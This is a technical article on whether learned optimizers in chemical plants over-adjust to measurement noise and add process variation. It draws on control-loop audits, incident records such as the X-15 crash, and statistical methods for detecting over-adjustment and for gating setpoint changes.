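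Evonik Oxeno's system, COMPAS, only advises. An editor of Evonik's own magazine described it in an article there on 16 November 2026. The company uses COMPAS at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One use is producing 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

The developers first checked a conventional physical simulation against plant data, then used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios. AI models trained on these scenarios can reproduce the simulation's results in a fraction of a second. The system uses current plant data to recommend, within seconds, an efficient way to run the plant, and an operator decides whether to follow the advice.

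Training on simulated scenarios avoids the bias that operators' past corrections cause in plant records. It does not remove noise from the current readings, so the recommendations could still change needlessly from moment to moment. An operator may ignore small changes in the advice, but people also over-adjust, as the students with the catapult did. The article does not report how often the advice changes or how often operators follow it.

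In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The team hopes for savings of 9% to 18% in the long term. The article presents COMPAS as an alternative to running with a wide safety margin on quality. If the savings come from a smaller margin, steady quality matters more than before, but the article doesn't report the variation in purity or the rate of off-specification product. It also doesn't give the baseline for the 6%, and a saving of that size could partly reflect a change in feed or production rate.

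Neither company's account compares variance before and after installation, describes planned periods with the software switched off, or reports a randomized comparison. A brief search of research papers found no such comparison for any other plant with a learned optimizer, though companies may have unpublished data. Manufacturers can publish such figures, as Vander Wiel and colleagues did for General Electric's polymer plant.

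## What do industrial incident records say about over-adjustment?

In the accidents and audits described here, no investigator or auditor blamed a learned optimizer for reacting to noise. These records do not include the investigations of the US Chemical Safety Board, the European Union's eMARS database of major accidents or the public databases of AI incidents, any of which could contain a relevant case. There is much more evidence about conventional controllers. Audits covering thousands of them found that many perform badly, and one firm concluded that most make their processes less steady. The auditors mainly blame sticking valves and poor tuning, and they do not count reactions to noise separately.

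### Accidents involving control systems

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses real incidents to show how control systems fail. Its analysis dates from the 1995 first edition, so it predates modern learned optimizers. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary causes of the 34 incidents were inadequate specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%).

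These categories show when somebody made the mistake, not what the controller did as a result. An incident in which a controller overcorrected would count under specification if an engineer had specified the wrong gain, or under changes after commissioning if somebody had retuned the controller. The percentages therefore can't show how often control action added variation. The 20% (seven incidents) under changes after commissioning is still relevant to optimizers that keep learning, because they continue to change the control system.

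### Audits of ordinary control loops

Audits are a better guide to how often controllers add variation because they also cover plants that have had no accident. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (Desborough and Miller) reports a large audit by the automation company Honeywell from around 2000. *Control Valve Performance* (Beall, 2025) gives results from EnTech, a Canadian firm headed by W. L. Bialkowski that specialized in pulp and paper mills. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) reports on plants that use monitoring software from Nash's company, Control Station.

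| Auditor | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | 26,000 PID controllers | 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair, 10% poor, 36% not in effective automatic control |
| EnTech | More than 5,000 loops | 80% increased variability: 30% because of valves, 30% because of tuning, 20% because of design |
| Control Station | Loops at 116 plants | 14% mostly outside their normal mode, 20% in need of tuning, 5% with badly sticking valves |

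Honeywell's software combined a measure of oscillation with a minimum-variance benchmark, which compares a loop's variance with the lowest that feedback could achieve. A controller that fully corrected every error on a stable process would score badly on this benchmark because it would double the variance, but so would a controller that responded too slowly to drift. Honeywell rated both sluggish and oscillating loops as "fair" or "poor". These two categories make up 32% of the sample, which is a rough upper limit on the share that oscillated, and half of the loops in effective automatic control. The 36% of the sample not in effective automatic control had spent more than 30% of the recorded time in manual mode or with their output stuck at a limit.

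Some of the "poor" loops controlled the liquid level in surge vessels, tanks that absorb fluctuations in flow. A controller that holds the level in such a tank almost constant passes each fluctuation on to the next unit. Desborough and Miller therefore rated these controllers by how much variation they passed on, rather than how steady they kept the level. An optimizer whose reward penalized every deviation in the level of the methanol column's feed tank would likewise pass fluctuations on to the column.

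EnTech's figure of 80% is much higher, but it is weaker evidence. Beall does not explain how EnTech decided that a loop increased variability. The obvious method is to compare the same loop with its controller on and off. Pulp and Paper Canada gives nearly the same figure for pulp and paper mills, so the figure may not apply to chemical plants. EnTech also worked on improving process performance, so the mills that hired it may have had more problems than most.

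The Control Station figures are better, perhaps partly because plants that pay for monitoring software tend to look after their loops. The figures also depend on the definition of a sticking valve, and Nash counts a valve only if the sticking exceeds 2%. EnTech's *Control Valve Dynamic Specification* (1998) sets a stricter limit of 1% for an ordinary valve, covering sticking and lost motion combined. Hägglund's *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control* cites a paper-mill audit in which about 30% of loops had valves that stuck or had mechanical play.

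However, a strict limit can exaggerate the problem. Engineers at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa, tested the valves of seven troublesome loops. All seven failed the 1% limit, but Desborough and Miller report that only three were causing the poor control.

### How a controller creates its own variation

Suppose the reflux valve on the methanol column sticks when the water content is slightly too high. The controller signals for a little more reflux, but the valve does not move. The error remains, so the controller keeps increasing its signal until the valve jumps. By then the signal is too large, so the water content falls too far, and the same thing happens in the other direction. Engineers call this repeating swing a limit cycle. In one of Beall's comparisons, the flow varied by about 0.2% from peak to trough with a good valve, and by about 2% with a valve that moved only in steps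 of about 1%.

This is over-adjustment in the sense that the controller's corrections cause the errors. But it would happen even with perfect measurements, so the valve figures in the audits are not evidence that controllers react to noise. Poor tuning is closer to that problem, although it also includes controllers that adjust too little.

Delay can make a control loop amplify existing variation even when the valve works properly. EnTech calculates that disturbances recurring at the loop's natural frequency grow by 35% if engineers set the loop's response time to twice the delay, and by 16% if they set it to five times the delay. EnTech recommends at least four times, which keeps the increase below 20%.

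One faulty control loop can disturb a large part of a plant. *Peak performance* (Horch, Cox and Bonavita, 2007) describes two distillation columns at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, where most of the measurements rose and fell every 68 minutes. The plant's experts had several theories about the cause, and diagnostic software from the automation company ABB pointed to a single level controller. When engineers made that controller four to five times as aggressive, it cycled much faster, and the 68-minute cycle disappeared from the other measurements. This suggested that the loop was the source and that its valve was probably at fault.

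In a second case at Eastman, the pressure in a pipe fed by four vaporizers rose and fell every 220 seconds. A sticking valve on one vaporizer caused the swings, though staff had first suspected a different vaporizer, the one that controlled the pressure. Horch and Bonavita worked for ABB, which sells the software, but experiments in the plant confirmed both diagnoses.

A cycle like the one in the columns could easily mislead an optimizer. If the optimizer took one reading an hour, the 68-minute cycle would look like a slow wave lasting eight and a half hours, much like drift. The optimizer might then correct for a high reading and make the cycle's next low point, about half an hour later, even lower. Averaging the readings over each hour would remove most of the false wave. Hägglund advises against letting a controller adapt while its loop is oscillating.

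BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland used a conventional optimizer to maximize the feed to a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In 1998 the temperatures in one of the hydrocracker's reactors began to cycle, and the cycle spread through the unit. Desborough and Miller report that the optimizer could not run safely under these conditions. Engineers found that four important PID controllers were badly tuned. They retuned these, updated a few of the predictive controller's models and changed some temperature limits. The optimizer could then run again, and throughput rose.

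### A resin dryer reset every hour

People also over-adjust factory equipment by hand. An SPC for Excel article describes a plant that dried resin to a target water content of 0.10% and measured the water content every hour. Operators raised the dryer temperature when a reading was above the target and lowered it when a reading was below. According to the article, these adjustments increased the variation in water content.

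The article does not name the plant or give its readings, so its account is more an illustration than a documented result. The operators' corrections would have been harmful if the moisture varied only randomly, but they could have helped if it drifted, as similar corrections did at General Electric's polymer plant.

### The X-15 crash

One well-documented accident with a self-adjusting controller involved an aircraft, not a factory. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research plane operated by NASA and the US Air Force, broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

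The X-15 flew through both thick and very thin air, so no single gain suited the whole flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains how its controller, the MH-96, adjusted the gain. The controller monitored its own output at the frequencies where engineers expected instability to appear. It raised the gain when that output was small and lowered the gain when the output grew too large. Noise at those frequencies could therefore lower the gain even when the aircraft was stable. Engineers had written this rule, so the controller was not a learned optimizer.

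*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams did not have reliable control during the disturbance. The aircraft turned away from its direction of travel and went into a spin, then came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

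Investigators have emphasized different causes. The original accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Dydek and colleagues focused on the controller, simulating the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. In their simulation, the MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller could. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading and the final oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin.

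Barshi and colleagues blame a combination of failures: managers had not required proper testing of the experiment that caused the arcing, the aircraft was not designed to warn Adams of the possible control problems, and ground controllers did not warn him either. They conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear. They also conclude that the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control.

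Electrical noise therefore started the accident, but the final oscillation was probably not a direct response to it, because the oscillation began 44 seconds after the disturbance ended. The MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. As the aircraft fell into denser air, each movement of a control surface had a stronger effect, so a gain that had been safe higher up could become too large. A factory controller overcorrects for the same reason when an input has more effect on the process than its software was designed for.

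### When extra variation becomes dangerous

Extra variation matters most when a process runs close to a limit. Suppose the methanol column averages 0.85% water with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, which puts the 1% limit three standard deviations away. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about one in 740 exceeds the limit. With readings every five minutes, this happens about once every two and a half days.

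If an optimizer raises the standard deviation by 20%, to 0.06, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away. About one reading in 160 then exceeds it, or one every 13 hours, 4.6 times as often as before. On a stable process, a controller that removed 61% of each error would cause this 20% increase in standard deviation. If its readings arrived one period late, removing 43% would be enough. If the extra variation were a regular swing, like that from a sticking valve, readings would cross the limit about 3.9 times as often as before.

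Too much water in the methanol is a quality problem, but the same calculation applies to a pressure that triggers an emergency shutdown. Shutdown limits are usually further from normal operation, so the proportional increase is larger.

| Distance from average to limit | Increase in crossings when the standard deviation rises by 20% |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 4.6 times |
| 4 standard deviations | 14 times |
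| 5 standard deviations | 54 times |

If the limit is five standard deviations from the average, a pressure checked every five minutes would cross it about once in 33 years. With a standard deviation 20% larger, it would cross about 1.6 times a year. If the shutdown system failed on one demand in a hundred, the plant could expect a dangerous failure about once in 60 years instead of once in 3,300. Real processes rarely follow the normal distribution so far from the average, so these figures illustrate how sensitive the risk is to extra variation and are not predictions for any particular plant.

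### Why the records could miss the problem

Most plants would notice the extra variation before it caused an accident. They could lower the average to restore the margin, discard the bad product, replace valves that wear out early or accept more shutdowns. None of these would normally appear in a database of major accidents.

Companies' reported savings from fixing bad loops suggest that these costs can be large. In Automation World's *Milestone for Honeywell Loop Scout*, Miller says that one customer saved $625,000 by fixing an oscillating part of its process and another saved $1.7 million by fixing a sticky valve on a reactor's feed. These are anecdotes from a company selling a monitoring service, so they show that the cost can be high but don't establish what is typical.

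Operators can also remove the evidence of over-adjustment by switching a bad controller to manual. Beall describes a liquefied natural gas plant where the loop controlling the feed gas cycled so badly that it had to stay in manual, even though its valve had cost $1 million. Switching to manual steadies the process, so nobody has a reason to file a report, but it also stops the loop's normal corrections. Many of the 36% of controllers that Honeywell counted as out of automatic control may have been switched to manual for this reason.

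Investigators may miss over-adjustment even after an accident because, unlike a stuck valve, needless corrections are visible only in detailed records of the readings and the controller's output. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller wrote that most plant control systems could not easily supply readings every second. Plants now store far more data, but an investigator still has to estimate what the process would have done without the corrections.

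Learned optimizers are also too new and too rare for a lack of known accidents to be very reassuring. Suppose these optimizers had run for 100 plant-years without a reported accident from over-adjustment. Even if plants reported every such accident, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per 100 plant-years, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If plants reported only one in ten, the rate could be as high as 30 per 100 plant-years.

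## How can a plant tell that an optimizer is adding variation?

A plant can look for over-adjustment in its ordinary records, or test for it by switching the optimizer off for a while. The control chart of the output, where most people would start, is a poor guide because a controller removes the signs of a fault from the output while the fault continues.

### How a controller hides a fault

Suppose a fault on the methanol column suddenly raises the water content by 0.10 points. An optimizer with a correction gain λ of 0.2 removes a fifth of the remaining error at each adjustment, so 80% of the jump is left after one period, 64% after two and 11% after ten. By then the optimizer has changed the reflux enough to cancel the other 89%. The result is fault masking, in which the water content looks almost normal but the fault is still there and the column is using more energy to compensate.

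The output chart has only a few readings in which to catch such a fault, which Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, calls a "window of opportunity". If a shift is twice the standard deviation of the readings, a three-sigma chart has an 82% chance of catching it within ten readings when nobody adjusts the process. With λ at 0.2, the chance falls to 31%, and most of that comes from the first three readings. (Both figures assume that the noise is independent and normally distributed.)

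In *Process Improvement in Feedback Adjustment*, Lee and Kim (2012) took the metal-film example from Box and added a lasting shift of 33 units, three times the standard deviation of the noise, near the end of the series. By their formula, only 3.5 units of the shift remain in the output ten periods later, while the deposition rate has dropped by about 25 units. They propose software that searches the latest few readings for this fading pattern. In the example, it detected the lasting shift one reading after it began and estimated its size at 32.5 units. However, the software was given the exact parameters of the process, which a plant would have to estimate.

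Masking can also mislead people who experiment on a plant. *Exploring the Use of Design of Experiments in Industrial Processes* (Capaci, Bergquist and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated chemical plant in which the reactor's stirrer ran at a setting of 40% or 60% for 50 hours at a time. The average reactor temperature was 120.40 °C in all twelve runs, but the controller set the cooling water to about 42.5% at the slower speed and 39.8% at the faster one. Anyone who looked only at the temperature would have concluded that the stirring speed made no difference.

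### Charting the input as well

Tsung simulated four kinds of process to compare a chart of the input with a chart of the output. In each simulation, the controller minimized the average squared error, and the process underwent a sudden shift of two standard deviations of the uncontrolled output. Each chart gave a false alarm about once in 370 readings. The table shows the average number of readings before each chart detected the shift. The correlations in the first column follow from Tsung's parameters.

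| Correlation between successive readings without control | Input chart | Output chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.89 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.40 | 56.2 | 2.9 |
| −0.89 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Disturbances in continuous plants usually persist, so the rows with positive correlations are more relevant. The average in the second row misleadingly makes the output chart look twice as fast. By Tsung's formulas, the output chart catches the shift at the first reading about 96% of the time, but otherwise takes about 95 readings on average. In the single run that Tsung plots for this case, the output chart missed the shift for all 50 readings, while the input chart caught it at the 16th.

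A plant rarely knows in advance which chart will be quicker, so Tsung recommends monitoring both. Two charts raise more false alarms than one, but engineers can compensate by widening the limits from 3 to about 3.2 standard deviations. Another option is Hotelling's T², a single number that measures how unusual the input and output are as a pair. It can work better than separate charts when the two are strongly correlated, but it can work worse if that correlation is badly estimated. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2020) suggests that separate charts may also make it easier to understand how the disturbance and the controller each affect the process.

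On a drifting column, the reflux has to wander to cancel the drift. An input chart with fixed limits will therefore eventually raise an alarm, even if nothing has broken. The alarm shows how much the optimizer is compensating for, but not whether its adjustments are too large.

An engineer can tell, at least roughly, by using the input and output records to reconstruct how the process would have behaved without control, as the researchers did at General Electric's polymer plant. Tsung shows that, under the best possible controller, the output loses exactly as much variance as the input gains. On a stable process, the input's movement only adds to the output's variance. With a λ of 0.5 on a stable process, the measured variance is 1.33σ² and the reconstructed variance is σ², so the optimizer is adding variation.

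This check depends heavily on the process gain. If the engineer believes the input has twice its true effect, the reconstructed variance in the same example is also 1.33σ², and the optimizer appears harmless.

### The correlation between successive readings

Over-adjustment also affects the order of the readings. On a stable process, a high reading leads to a correction that lowers the next one, so successive readings tend to fall on opposite sides of the average. With *V* for the variance of the offset, as before, the covariance of one reading with the next is

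(1 − λ)V − λσ² = −λσ²/(2 − λ)

Dividing this by the output variance, 2σ²/(2 − λ), gives a correlation of −λ/2. Under full correction it is −0.5.

Drift pushes the correlation upwards, because part of each error survives into the next reading. If *q* is again the ratio of drift to noise, the correlation becomes

(*q*(1 − λ) − λ²)/(2λ + *q*)

| Correction gain λ | Stable process | Drifting process (*q* = 0.05) |
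|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.49 |

The correlation is zero at exactly the best gain. A negative value means the optimizer corrects too much and a positive value means it corrects too little, so an engineer can use the sign without knowing *q*. The correlation can also be zero when a process is stable and nobody is adjusting it, but then the input does not move.

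Strong over-adjustment shows up quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 30 readings if the correlation is −0.5, 125 if it is −0.25 and 785 if it is −0.1. At one reading every five minutes, 785 readings take nearly three days.

The sign of the correlation is easy to misread when measurements arrive late. If they are one period late on a stable process, the correlation between successive readings is +λ/2, positive as it would be if the optimizer were too cautious. The negative correlation, −λ/2, appears between readings two periods apart. The engineer therefore has to know the delay and compare readings far enough apart for a correction to have taken effect. The readings should also be raw rather than smoothed, and spaced at the interval at which the optimizer acts.

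### The minimum-variance benchmark

Honeywell's audit used the minimum-variance benchmark, which engineers often call the Harris index after Thomas Harris, who showed how to calculate it from routine data. *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, by Harris and Seppala, explains the method.

Feedback cannot remove a disturbance before a correction has had time to work. Suppose *b* periods pass between a change in the input and its first effect on the output. During those periods, a new random shock affects the output in the same way whatever the controller does. The engineer fits a time-series model to the recorded errors, which expresses each error *y* as the latest shock *s* plus what remains of earlier shocks:

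*y*ₜ = *s*ₜ + ψ₁*s*ₜ₋₁ + ψ₂*s*ₜ₋₂ + …

The terms up to ψ_{b−1} are out of the controller's reach. The minimum variance is therefore

(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_{b−1}) × the variance of the shocks

The index is the actual variance divided by this minimum. The calculation requires only the delay, not an experiment on the plant or a model of how the input affects the output.

When a correction takes effect by the next reading (*b* = 1), the minimum variance is the variance of the shocks. On a stable process, the index is then 1.33 for a λ of 0.5 and 2 for full correction. Entering the wrong delay distorts the index. If readings arrive one period late and λ is 0.5, the correct index is 1.6, but an engineer who enters a delay one period too long will get 1.28.

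On the drifting column, gains of 0.1 and 0.4 give almost the same index, 1.05 and 1.06, but the first gain is too low and the second is too high. The sign of the correlation between successive readings distinguishes them, since it is +0.14 at the lower gain and −0.15 at the higher one.

*Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002) calls the benchmark generally too pessimistic, partly because it ignores limits on the input. A less strict version allows errors to die away gradually, for example by half each period. This suits a controller that must move its valve gently. But on a stable process, an optimizer with a λ of 0.5 gets a perfect score even though it raises the variance by a third.

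The index is also invalid while a loop is oscillating, and it requires uncompressed data. Plant databases often save space by storing a reading only when it differs enough from the value predicted from earlier readings. In one example from Dumont and colleagues, the variance of a loop's error was 32.15 in the raw data and 53.85 in the compressed data, although the two plots looked much the same. An engineer who compared raw readings from before an installation with compressed readings from after it would have found a false 67% increase in variance.

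The benchmark works well for ruling out the controller as the cause. *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis* (Kozub, 2002) describes an industrial loop that varied more than its specification allowed. Its variance was already close to the minimum, so a better feedback controller could not have met the specification. Kozub concluded that the plant needed to reduce the disturbances at their source.

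A learned optimizer may beat the benchmark if it uses other measurements, such as the composition of the feed before it reaches the column, because the minimum applies only to feedback from the output. A newer benchmark covers controllers designed directly from data. *Fundamental Limits of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) calculates the smallest performance loss that any such controller can have compared with one designed with exact knowledge of the process.

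None of these benchmarks shows what would happen without the optimizer. An index of 1.33 could come from a stable process with a λ of 0.5, where switching the optimizer off would reduce the variance by a quarter. It could also come from the drifting column with a λ of 0.76, where switching it off would let the water content drift without limit. The correlation is negative in both cases, so the plant has to switch the optimizer off to tell them apart.

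### Switching the optimizer on and off

Hulbert (2002), in *Evaluation of the Economic Benefits of Milling Circuit Control*, recommends alternating short periods with the new controller and the old one, with at least four pairs and preferably many more. Comparing results before and after installation is usually misleading because other things can change too. Hulbert gives examples from ore-grinding mills: the ore changes, linings wear, someone recalibrates an instrument, or staff repair an old fault while installing the new system.

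A fixed alternation can still coincide with another cycle. If the optimizer always ran by day, colder cooling water at night could make it look bad. The mining consultancy JKTech therefore randomizes the order within each pair of neighbouring shifts, according to *AI and Data-Driven Decision Making*, a conference paper. JKTech has often found that night shifts recover more metal than day shifts.

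The test takes longer when the optimizer adds less variation. The table gives the number of independent, normally distributed readings needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level.

| Correction gain λ on a stable process | Increase in variance | Readings in each condition | Time at one reading every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65 | 5.5 hours |
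| 0.5 | 33% | 380 | 32 hours |
| 0.2 | 11% | 2,800 | 10 days |

Real readings are rarely independent. Full correction makes successive readings correlated, which raises the 65 readings needed to about 80. Persistent disturbances raise the number far more. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 and fades steadily as readings get further apart, each condition needs about 9.5 times as many readings. Detecting an 11% increase would then take about three months in each condition. Reading the instrument more often would hardly help, because the extra readings would mostly repeat earlier ones.

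*Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System* (2025) describes a trial of this kind at a Brazilian iron-ore mill. For 67 days the plant switched its advanced controller on and off in alternate weeks. The controller combined conventional predictive control with fixed expert rules, so it was not a learned optimizer. The study reports significant gains in throughput and stability, based on more than 19 million recorded values. But its test for a difference in variability assumes independent values, and the trial covered only about ten separate weeks. With millions of values, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in such a test.

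The analysts also removed outliers and periods outside normal operation. These filters discarded 20% of the values recorded with the controller off but only 9% of those with it on, so the comparison probably understates how much the controller steadied the mill. If an optimizer made the process less steady, the same filters would hide some of the harm. Hulbert advises engineers to set the rules for rejecting data before the test begins.

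A safer analysis calculates one figure for each block, such as the average squared miss, and compares the two blocks in each pair. This treats the blocks, rather than the readings, as the independent results. Four pairs are then too few for a test that relies only on the randomized order. Even if the optimizer did worse in all four, there would be a 12.5% chance of a result that lopsided, in either direction, if the optimizer made no difference. With six pairs, the chance would be about 3%.

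Carry-over is also a problem, because the start of each block still reflects the previous one. In the simulated chemical plant, Capaci and colleagues discarded the first 24 hours of each 50-hour run when they measured operating costs. Hulbert suggests blocks of about a day for ball mills, where fine ore stays in the circuit for about an hour, but about a week if the test includes the equipment downstream. On the column, an optimizer with a λ of 0.2 needs about 20 adjustments to remove 99% of an offset left by the previous block.

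The plant also has to choose the setpoint for the off blocks. If it freezes the optimizer's last setpoint, it keeps the noise the optimizer had just copied into it. On a stable process with a λ of 0.5, the average squared miss from the target would be 1.33σ² whether the optimizer was on or was off with its last setpoint frozen, so the test would show no harm. Starting each off block from the average of many recent setpoints avoids most of this error.

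Block length matters on a drifting process too. If λ is 0.5 and *q* is 0.05, the variance is 1.40σ² with the optimizer on. An off block that starts on target and lasts half an hour has an average squared miss of about 1.15σ², which makes the optimizer look harmful. If the block lasts a day, the average is about 8.2σ², and the optimizer looks excellent. The fairest comparison is with how the plant would run without the optimizer, including any corrections operators would make. Automatic shutdown limits stay active in both conditions.

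Some plants cannot safely switch the optimizer off for long. Hulbert notes that they can instead compare it with a weaker version of the same control strategy. On a stable process, reducing the gain λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, and detecting that drop takes about 190 independent readings in each condition. If the variance falls when λ falls, the original gain was too high.

If a plant has only an imperfect trial, statistical methods can adjust for trends and changes in the feed. In *Practical problems in running statistically valid plant trials, and their solution*, Napier-Munn (2008) reviews several of these methods and judges none of them as good as a formal design such as a paired trial.

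### Why savings do not answer the question

Lower energy use, such as the steam savings at ENEOS Materials and Evonik, does not show whether a process has become steadier. Suppose an optimizer raises the average water content of the methanol from 0.80% to 0.86%, which takes less boil-up, but also raises the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.06 percentage points. The energy bill falls, but readings above the 1% limit rise from about one in 32,000 to one in 100. With the original standard deviation, the same average would have saved about the same energy and put only one reading in 390 over the limit.

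Hulbert separates the benefit of steadier operation from the benefit of better setpoints by comparing controllers at the same average settings. Mintek, the South African research organization where Hulbert worked, used this method to compare its own flotation controller with conventional control. Recovery of the valuable mineral almost always improved by around 1%, and the whole gain came from smaller fluctuations. A plant could test a learned optimizer the same way by holding the setpoints in the off blocks at the average that the optimizer chose in the on blocks.

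Forecast improvements are weaker evidence than measured savings. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) evaluated a controller that only gave advice, so there were no readings from the process under its control. The study compared the controller's predicted results with historical production across 16 batches, using an index that divides the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit by three standard deviations. The predictions scored much better, but a model's predictions leave out noise it cannot foresee, so they would tend to look steadier than real production even if the controller's advice made the process worse.

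## How much evidence should an optimizer need before it changes a setpoint?

An optimizer should change a setpoint when the expected benefit outweighs the cost of the move and the risk of reacting to noise. A plant can enforce this with software that checks each recommended change before it reaches the controllers. Miletic and Marlin (1996), in *Results analysis for real-time optimization (RTO)*, warned that a real-time optimizer might respond to measurement noise and change a plant's operation too often. Their remedy, results analysis, checks whether the recommended setpoints differ from the current ones by more than noise alone would produce. In their *On-line Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization* (1998), only recommendations that passed such a test went to the plant, and in case studies the plant made fewer changes and more profit.

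### Measuring the noise in a recommendation

On the methanol column, the analyser's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. If the optimizer raises the boil-up by 0.4% for every 0.01 points of excess water, noise alone gives the recommended boil-up a standard deviation of 2%. A recommended increase of 3% is weak evidence that a change is needed, because it is only 1.5 standard deviations. Noise would almost never produce a recommended increase of 8%, which is four standard deviations.

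Cheng and Zafiriou (2002), in *Results Analysis for Iterative Feedback Steady-State Optimization*, do the same for several setpoints at once. Their software first collects readings while the plant is steady and calculates the covariance matrix *U*, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. It then uses a model of the plant to work out *S*, how far each measurement error would move each recommended setpoint. The covariance of the recommended setpoints is

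*Q* = *S* *U* *S*ᵀ

If *d* is the list of recommended changes, the test statistic is Hotelling's T², used here on setpoints rather than on readings:

T² = *d*ᵀ *Q*⁻¹ *d*

With one setpoint, T² is the square of the recommended change, measured in standard deviations. With two, it also accounts for noise that moves both together. Suppose noise in the purity readings tends to push the recommended reflux and boil-up in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9. If the optimizer recommends raising each by two standard deviations, T² is only 4.2, because noise often produces that pattern. If it recommends raising one and lowering the other by the same amounts, T² is 80.

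The software makes the change only if T² exceeds a limit. For *m* setpoints and *N* readings, the limit is

*m*(*N* + 1)(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − *m*)) × *F*

where *F* comes from a standard statistical table and depends on how many false changes the plant will accept. With two setpoints, 50 readings and a 1% false-change rate, the limit is 10.53. With unlimited readings it would be 9.21. The difference allows for error in estimating the noise from only 50 readings.

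The test's accuracy depends on the model behind *S*. If the model predicts twice the true effect of a setpoint on the measurements, the software's estimate of the noise in the recommendation will be half the true value. With a single setpoint, a test designed to pass 1% of pure-noise changes would then pass almost 20% of them. The present setpoint may also be noisy if the optimizer chose it from earlier readings. When the old and new recommendations are equally noisy, a test that ignores the noise in the old one passes about 7% of pure-noise changes instead of 1%.

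### A simulated reactor

Cheng and Zafiriou tried the test on a simulated reactor that turns two raw materials into two products. The optimizer chose the reactor temperature and the feed rate of one raw material, using a model with the wrong reaction rates. The researchers added 1.2% noise to the measured concentrations.

Without the test, the optimizer improved operation for the first 22 periods, correcting for its faulty model as it went. After that, it was close to the best operating point, where noise outweighed any remaining error in the setpoints, and the optimizer kept moving the setpoints without improving operation. With the test, the plant stopped changing its setpoints after period 22. The test also blocked one useful change, in period 14, but this did not affect the overall result. This was a single simulated run, so it shows that the test can work but not how often the test blocks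 useful changes or allows useless ones.

Cheng and Zafiriou remark that the wandering cost little true profit, though needless changes may bring other operating costs. The loss is small because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. If a boil-up 5% away from the best value costs 1% of profit, one 1% away costs only about 0.04%, since the loss grows with the square of the error. Near a flat optimum, the main reasons to block needless changes are therefore the process upsets and equipment wear they cause.

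When the best operating point lies on a limit, as it does on the methanol column, profit falls steadily on one side of the limit and the product fails its specification on the other. A small needless move can then cost much more than it would if profit were flat around the best point.

### When a dead band pays

A dead band is a simpler rule under which the controller makes no change while its forecast of the error stays within a range around zero. Once the forecast leaves that range, the controller corrects the whole forecast error. Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, trace the idea to a 1963 paper by Box and Jenkins, who compared a chemical process with a machine tool. Resetting a machine tool can cost the same however small the correction, because somebody has to stop production. Box and Jenkins showed that, with this fixed cost, a dead band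 gives the lowest total cost if the process drifts and the loss from being off target grows with the square of the error.

A dead band makes adjustments less frequent but increases the output variance. On the drifting column, where the drift-to-noise ratio *q* is 0.05, a controller with no dead band and the best gain of 0.2 adjusts every five minutes, and the output variance is 1.25σ². With a dead band of one σ on either side of the target, it adjusts about once every 26 readings, or just over two hours, and the variance rises to about 1.45σ². On a stable column, the controller with the dead band would run for about 560 readings on average, nearly two days, before making its first needless adjustment.

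The best width for the band depends only weakly on the cost of an adjustment. For wide bands, it grows with the fourth root of that cost, so the cost must rise sixteenfold before the band should double. If adjustments cost nothing, it is usually better to have no band on a drifting process and to make a small correction after every reading. An optimizer that sends setpoints electronically may be close to this case, unless each change upsets the process or wears out a valve.

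Inaccurate adjustments are another reason for a dead band. Del Castillo and Göb cite work by Jensen and Vardeman showing that a similar rule is best even when adjustments are free, provided each one differs from its intended size by a random amount. A sticking valve causes such errors, and so might a language-model agent that gives different answers to the same readings.

### Limits on the size of a move

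Many plants also cap how far an optimizer may move a setpoint at one time. According to Ronholm and Marlin, in *Move Moderation in Real-Time Optimization Systems*, industrial practice is to combine such a cap with a required minimum increase in predicted profit.

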